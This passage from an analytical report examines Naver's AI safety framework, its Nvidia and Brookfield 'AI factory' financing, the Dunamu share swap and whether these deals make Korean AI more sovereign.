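Naver's record on thresholds is weaker. The 2024 "do not deploy" box was the right kind of rule, but Naver did not specify a measurable level of risk that would put a system in it, and it set no threshold at all for loss of control. The 2026 version is further from the commitments, because in it Naver neither states an intolerable level of risk nor promises to hold back a model that exceeds one.

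Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also found the 2024 framework thin. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Naver scored 10%, ahead of only Cohere at 8%. The median was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. Naver came closest to the others on governance, with 18% against a median of 20%. It scored 7% on both identifying risks and analysing them.

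These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with careful engineers and a short document would score badly. The study also came from SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies assessed. Neither point accounts for Naver's missing thresholds.

Outsiders would need test results to judge whether Naver has done what it promised. Neither version of the framework gives the date or outcome of any quarterly assessment. Naver told Edaily that it had reviewed the safety of AI Tab at every stage from design to launch, but Edaily's report gives no findings. Naver also says it regularly shares its safety work through publications such as an "AI Safety Progress Report", which would be the natural place for test results.

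Naver has been more open about everyday harms. In April 2024 it held a public challenge in which participants tried to make language models produce harmful output in seven areas, including discrimination, disinformation and cyberattacks. Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs* reported that Naver's model did well in an evaluation that covered social bias. Both exercises are useful, but neither tests for loss of control.

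On 22 May 2024, the second day of the summit, Naver signed a separate business pledge on responsible AI. Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'* lists cooperation with AI safety institutes and measures to identify AI-generated content among the pledge's terms. The 2026 framework adds a promise to label generated content that could mislead users.

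### Lee's list of risks and the company's

Lee's concerns barely overlap with Naver's. His main worry is that a few AIs could narrow how people see their past, even if their answers are accurate and harmless. In August 2024, Naver grouped the risks of AI into technical limitations (such as false answers and biased training data), misuse by scammers and others, and loss of control. None of these covers Lee's main worry, and neither does any category in the 2026 framework. The closest match in the framework is a line, under discrimination, about fostering experiences in which "diverse values coexist".

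In the Seoul speech as Naver published it, Lee did not mention loss of control, weapons, lost jobs or human extinction. This does not show that he dismisses them, since he had limited time and was announcing a framework that dealt with two of the four. Naver, not Lee, wrote the framework's warning about human disempowerment, and the executive the company quoted at the launch was Choi, who talked about cultural context. Lee's July 2026 remark about one or two groups manipulating AI comes closer to a warning about misuse by the technology's owners.

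Lee sounded much less cautious at a forum that Naver held with Seoul National University Hospital on 21 March 2025, five days before he rejoined the board. Naver had donated 30 billion won for a three-year research programme there. According to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Hae-jin, Returning to Naver, Makes Public Appearance* (2025), Lee said he had thought hard about how Naver could survive and lead in the AI era and concluded that medical AI was the key. "We must boldly ride the tremendous wave of AI," he told the audience. He said the first step was to invest in smart people.

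The danger Lee raises in these remarks is that Naver will fall behind. A donor addressing the researchers it funds has little reason to discuss risks at length, so the talk is weak evidence that Lee takes medical risks lightly. The talk is also consistent with the Seoul speech. If the danger is that too few companies build AI, Naver can help by building more of it, and faster. Loss of control and misuse are harder for a developer to address, because the right response may be to hold a model back.

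## What part has Lee played in Naver's AI investments, and do they reduce dependence?

Lee has met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, several times since June 2024 and has announced Naver's largest AI deals in person, but this doesn't show that he negotiated the terms. Choi and two other executives, Kim Namsun (investments) and Kim Yu-won (Naver Cloud), run most of the resulting work. The investments give Naver far more computing power but also tie it closely to one American supplier.

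### The Nvidia meetings and the Thai model

Lee, who was still global investment officer, first met Huang on 25 June 2024 at Nvidia's headquarters in California, and Choi also attended. The two companies promised to work together on models that respect regional cultures, according to The Korea Times' *Naver, Nvidia discuss 'sovereign AI'*. That account comes from a Naver official and does not quote Lee.

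They met again in Taiwan on 22 May 2025, at an Nvidia event for cloud companies. The same day, Naver Cloud signed a memorandum of understanding with Siam AI Cloud, a Thai company with strong government support. Lee and Choi attended the signing. The companies planned to build a Thai language model by the end of the year, combining Siam's Thai data and Nvidia chips with Naver's experience. They then planned to build an AI agent for tourism.

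The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Haejin Lee Meets Jensen Huang, Achieves Results in Sovereign AI* credits Lee in its headline, but the article also reports Naver's explanation that the agreement came from frequent working-level talks between Naver Cloud and Nvidia since 2024. Lee may have made those talks possible, but Naver Cloud's staff seem to have done most of the negotiating.

Kim Yu-won said the aim was to give Thailand the capability and control to develop and run AI at home. That is close to what Lee means by diversity. It also benefits Nvidia commercially, since Nvidia promotes sovereign AI in emerging markets where it can sell chips.

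### Naver Ventures and TwelveLabs

Lee hosted the June 2025 launch of Naver Ventures with Choi and Kim Namsun, whom Naver put in charge of it. Naver Ventures' first investment was in TwelveLabs, a Silicon Valley start-up whose AI lets users search videos for particular moments.

Naver did not disclose how much it invested in TwelveLabs. KED Global's *Naver Ventures to plant flag in Silicon Valley with TwelveLabs bet* (2025) lists Nvidia, Samsung Electronics and Intel among the other backers, and cites industry observers who expect Naver to use foreign technology to develop its own over time. A stake in a small AI company fits Lee's wish for many AI developers, but it does little for South Korea's independence, because the start-up is in the United States and Naver is one of several investors.

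### The Dunamu share swap

Lee's part in the deal with Dunamu, which runs the cryptocurrency exchange Upbit, is easier to document because he explained the reasons for it himself. On 27 November 2025, Lee, Choi and Dunamu's leaders presented a plan for Naver Financial, Naver's payments company, to take over Dunamu through a share exchange.

In the excerpt Naver published, Lee said that Naver looks like a giant in Korea but has about one-hundredth of the market value and research spending of global technology companies. He credited Naver's survival to investing in technology, trying things its larger rivals had overlooked, and joining forces with other companies. He said the main reason for the deal was the need for a partner in Web3 (internet services built on blockchains).

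Lee's figure for market value is about right. The price Nvidia paid for Naver shares in November 2026 valued the company at roughly $24 billion, while the largest American technology companies are worth trillions. Even if the merger doubled Naver's size, its rivals would still be 50 times larger.

A cryptocurrency exchange also doesn't obviously make a country less dependent on foreign AI. It could bring Naver money, engineers and financial data, and AI agents may one day pay for things with digital currencies. This would probably strengthen Naver, but it would help with sovereignty only if Naver spent the gains on technology it would otherwise have to get from abroad.

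The share swap between Naver Financial and Dunamu is not yet complete. Dunamu's shareholders would receive about 2.54 Naver Financial shares for each share they hold, and Dunamu would become a wholly owned subsidiary of Naver Financial. The deal has been postponed three times, according to Lee Yeon-woo (2026) in *Regulators weigh antitrust safeguards as Naver-Dunamu deal stalls*. Dunamu's shareholders are now due to vote on 26 February 2027, with the swap to follow on 31 March, according to 성 (2026) in *두나무·네이버파이낸셜 주식 교환 또 연기⋯내년 3월 31일 예정*. Naver plans to list the combined business on the stock market within five years of the swap.

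South Korea's Fair Trade Commission opened a formal review of Naver's takeover of Dunamu on 10 November 2026 and planned to finish it by the end of the year. *Antitrust review of Naver's Dunamu takeover to conclude by year-end* (Lee Min-hyung, 2026) reports that the commission is concerned about online payments, cryptocurrency exchanges and a possible future market in stablecoins, here meaning digital tokens tied to the won. The commission's examiner has judged that the remedies Naver Financial and Dunamu proposed would resolve the competition concerns, but the full commission can still approve the deal, reject it or impose conditions. The commission's concerns are a version of the monopoly objection to Lee Hae-jin's argument, which is that the mergers that help Naver stand up to foreign giants can leave Koreans with fewer companies to choose from.

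### The AI factory

Nvidia and Naver use "AI factory" to mean a large data centre built to train and run AI models. The two companies announced theirs on 8 June 2026, when Huang visited Naver's headquarters. Kim Yu-won had presented the idea at an Nvidia event six days earlier.

Lee and Huang took reporters' questions together. Lee argued that Naver was "already prepared" because it builds and runs its own data centres, and that it was the only company able to meet the sudden rise in demand, according to ZDNet Korea. Huang agreed, although Nvidia had also announced a very large AI factory with SK Group, a Korean conglomerate.

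Companies measure these sites by the electricity they can use. The plan has four steps:

- 55 megawatts in the first half of 2027
- 100 megawatts by the end of 2027
- 200 megawatts in 2028, enough for about 100,000 Nvidia chips
- one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) as a long-term goal, with no date.

In June, Naver planned to reach 200 megawatts partly by expanding overseas, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver and Nvidia to Build Gigawatt-Scale AI Factory... Strengthening Sovereign AI* (2026). By July, the company planned to put all 200 megawatts at Gak Sejong, its data centre in the city of Sejong. The final plan is for a gigawatt, which is nearly four times the site's maximum according to The Korea Times' *Naver joins hands with Nvidia to expand AI infrastructure* (2026). Most of that capacity would therefore have to go elsewhere, some of it abroad.

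#### How firm was the $10 billion?

At the San Francisco summit in July 2026, Lee and Huang signed a strategic investment agreement. Of the $10 billion that Lee announced there, only $1 billion would be invested in Naver itself, through Nvidia's purchase of new shares. Brookfield would spend up to $9 billion on chips and data-centre equipment that it would own, and Naver would pay for whatever else the project needed.

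The partners also described the deal differently. In its release, Naver wrote that "under the terms of the agreements" Brookfield "will fund" up to $9 billion. In its version, Nvidia called Brookfield's commitment a "nonbinding term sheet" and said its own investment depended on Naver securing at least $9 billion of committed financing. So in July Brookfield could still withdraw, and if it did, Nvidia could too.

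The financing took three more months. Lee and Choi discussed the project with Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, at Naver's headquarters on 3 September. Lee thanked Flatt for the investment and hoped the companies could lead the world market together, according to *Naver chairman meets Brookfield CEO, discusses AI data center business* (Nam, 2026). In October Korean lenders were still unsure whether enough customers would rent the chips to justify the cost, according to *Big AI ambitions, cautious lenders* (Choi Yeon-jae, 2026).

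Naver announced the signed Brookfield contract on 27 October, which met Nvidia's condition. Nvidia paid $1 billion on 6 November. The price per share was fixed in won, which had risen since July, so the money bought a 4.13% stake instead of the expected 4.54%. Seoul Shinmun's *[속보] 엔비디아, 네이버 3대 주주 된다…1조 3412억원 납입 완료 ‘지분 4.13% 확보’* (2026) reports that the money will go towards the AI factory and the chip rental business.

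There are therefore now contracts for the first phase but not for the full gigawatt, though Brookfield has said it wants to take part in later phases.

#### Who owns it, and who bears the risk?

김 (2026), in *네이버 브룩필드와 90억 달러 'AI 팩토리' 인프라 정식 계약*, sets out the structure:

1. Brookfield creates a company, provisionally called Asset Co., and owns all of it.
2. Asset Co. buys the chips and data-centre equipment.
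3. Naver Cloud runs the factory, rents the computing power from Asset Co. and sells it to customers.
4. Naver Cloud pays Asset Co. fees linked to its revenue from the business.
5. Naver guarantees those fees for up to eight years, until the end of 2034.

The guarantee covers up to 18.74 trillion won, or 65% of Naver's equity. That is about $14 billion at the exchange rate of Nvidia's payment, well above the $9 billion Brookfield may spend, presumably because the fees must repay Brookfield and earn it a return. Naver describes the guarantee as a way to build trust and says it involves no actual spending, which is true only while Naver Cloud pays its fees. Fees linked to revenue should fall if customers stay away, so Naver's risk depends a good deal on whether the contract also sets a minimum fee.

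Naver said in June that it and Nvidia would share the risks and profits, but their risks differ. Nvidia has $1 billion in Naver shares, which it can presumably sell one day, and gains a customer for about 100,000 chips, while Naver has guaranteed up to $14 billion.

#### Lee's part in the decision

Lee met the partners, signed with Huang and announced the deal. As a director, he also had a vote on issuing the new shares. Choi took responsibility for finding customers and promised in July to finish signing them up quickly, according to 정 (2026) in *엔비디아, 네이버 지분 4.5% 취득⋯"AI 인프라 사업 본격 확대"(종합)*.

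The deal also reduced Lee's influence somewhat. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 네이버 신주 인수대금 1조3412억원 납입⋯3대 주주로*, reports that Nvidia replaced him as Naver's third-largest shareholder and that his stake was set to fall from 4.03% to about 3.8%. Asked about dilution at the Dunamu press conference, Lee had said that business came first and shareholdings second. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 네이버에 1조3412억원 투자 확정⋯3대 주주로, 지분 4.13% 전망*, recalls that remark and treats the Nvidia investment as Lee's own choice. The reporter's interpretation is plausible, because Lee had little voting power to begin with and would have lost much more if the company fell behind.

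### Who controls each layer?

Both Naver and Nvidia call the project "sovereign". Whether it deserves the word depends on the layer:

| Layer | Who controls it | What a foreign partner could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs and supplies them; Brookfield's Asset Co. owns them | Nvidia could delay the next generation or raise its price |
| Capital | Brookfield funds the equipment; Nvidia owns 4.13% of Naver | Brookfield could decline to fund later phases |
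| Site and operation | Naver Cloud, in Sejong, using Nvidia's management software | Nvidia could stop supporting the software |
| Model | Naver, which is adapting HyperCLOVA X from an Nvidia model | Nvidia could stop releasing new open models |
| Data | Naver and its customers | Little, while Naver runs the site |

Naver's position is strongest in the bottom rows of the table. A Korean hospital or ministry could keep its records in Sejong with a Korean operator. Ownership of the equipment matters less than it might seem, because Naver says it controls Asset Co. despite holding no shares and will treat it as a subsidiary in its accounts. Brookfield would also have difficulty moving the chips abroad during the contract.

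In June 2026 Nvidia announced that Naver was developing HyperCLOVA X by fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from Nvidia. This means Naver is training Nvidia's model further on its own data. The data and the further training still fit Lee's 2025 promise of "proprietary technology", but the underlying model no longer does.

Naver can keep using its copy of an open model whatever Nvidia does later, so depending on Nvidia in this way is safer than renting a closed model from OpenAI. Naver also contributes to Nemotron's development through a coalition of AI companies. But if Nvidia stopped releasing such models, Naver would have to find another base or go back to training its own from scratch, and its engineers might by then be out of practice.

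### The government's model contest

Naver had already run into trouble over what counts as its own model. Naver Cloud was one of five teams in a government contest to develop a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. On 15 January 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT eliminated it after the first round, along with the AI business of the games company NC. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced.

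Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue but failed on independence, because its model used a vision encoder from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that a language model can process. The ministry accepted open-source designs but required teams to reset the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and train them from scratch. Naver had kept Qwen's trained weights.

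Naver had defended the encoder as a strategic choice that made its model compatible with other systems, and said it had developed the core of the model itself. After the decision, Naver said it respected the ministry's judgement, and it declined to compete for an extra place that the ministry then opened. There is no documented evidence that Lee was involved in choosing the encoder or in Naver's reply.

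Naver's defence makes engineering sense. Few users would care who trained the part that reads images, and rebuilding a good component costs money that could go into something new. But the contest was meant to fund independence, so the ministry's rule was reasonable. Naver has since moved further from meeting it. A HyperCLOVA X fine-tuned from Nemotron would fail by a much wider margin, because the borrowed part would be the language model itself.

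### More control, or a new dependence?

The AI factory offers Korean companies a real gain in security, even though its chips also come from an American company. Without it, many would rent computing power from American cloud companies, and their services could stop the same day if a provider or the US government cut them off. If Nvidia stopped selling to Naver, the chips already in Sejong would keep working, and Naver would have some years to look for a replacement before they became outdated.

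South Korea's government also appears to have no purely domestic alternative. In 2025 Nvidia announced that the science ministry would deploy up to 50,000 of the company's chips for sovereign AI, starting with 13,000 through Naver Cloud and two other Korean companies. The national programme would therefore also fail any definition of sovereign AI that excludes Nvidia chips.

Nvidia also depends on South Korea. Its *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future* quotes Huang as saying that the company could not have invented its AI supercomputers without a type of memory invented in Korea. This gives South Korea some leverage over Nvidia, but the memory makers hold it, and Naver would need the government or SK to use it on Naver's behalf.

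The objection is that Naver now relies on Nvidia at almost every layer. Nvidia supplies Naver's chips, much of the software that manages them and the base of Naver's language model, and it is one of Naver's largest shareholders. A dispute with Nvidia could now disrupt Naver's whole AI plan, whereas before Naver would have lost only its next order of chips. Turning to Korean rivals would do little to reduce this dependence, because SK and Hyundai are also building on Nvidia.

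This is especially awkward for Lee because he has always objected to concentration. Nvidia and Naver want to offer the Nemotron-based HyperCLOVA X for sovereign AI projects in Europe and the Middle East. If they succeed, several countries could have models with national names and local data that are all built on one American model and share some of its blind spots. Further training can change how a model answers questions about history or religion, but Naver would have to show that the answers had changed enough.

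The factory may not mainly serve Korean users. Nvidia and Naver say it will provide computing power to AI companies in South Korea and the United States, and Naver hopes for customers across Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Foreign customers would help pay Brookfield's fees, but they would also compete with Korean start-ups for the chips unless Naver reserves a share for the start-ups.

The AI factory makes South Korea less dependent on American cloud companies and Naver more dependent on Nvidia. It falls well short of the "complete control" over AI resources in The Korea Times' 2024 definition of sovereign AI. It comes closer to meeting Bae Seong-jun's looser standard, which requires only that decisions about the system stay in Korea. Naver would have a stronger claim to meeting that standard if it showed that it could afford to move its services to another company's chips or replace Nemotron.
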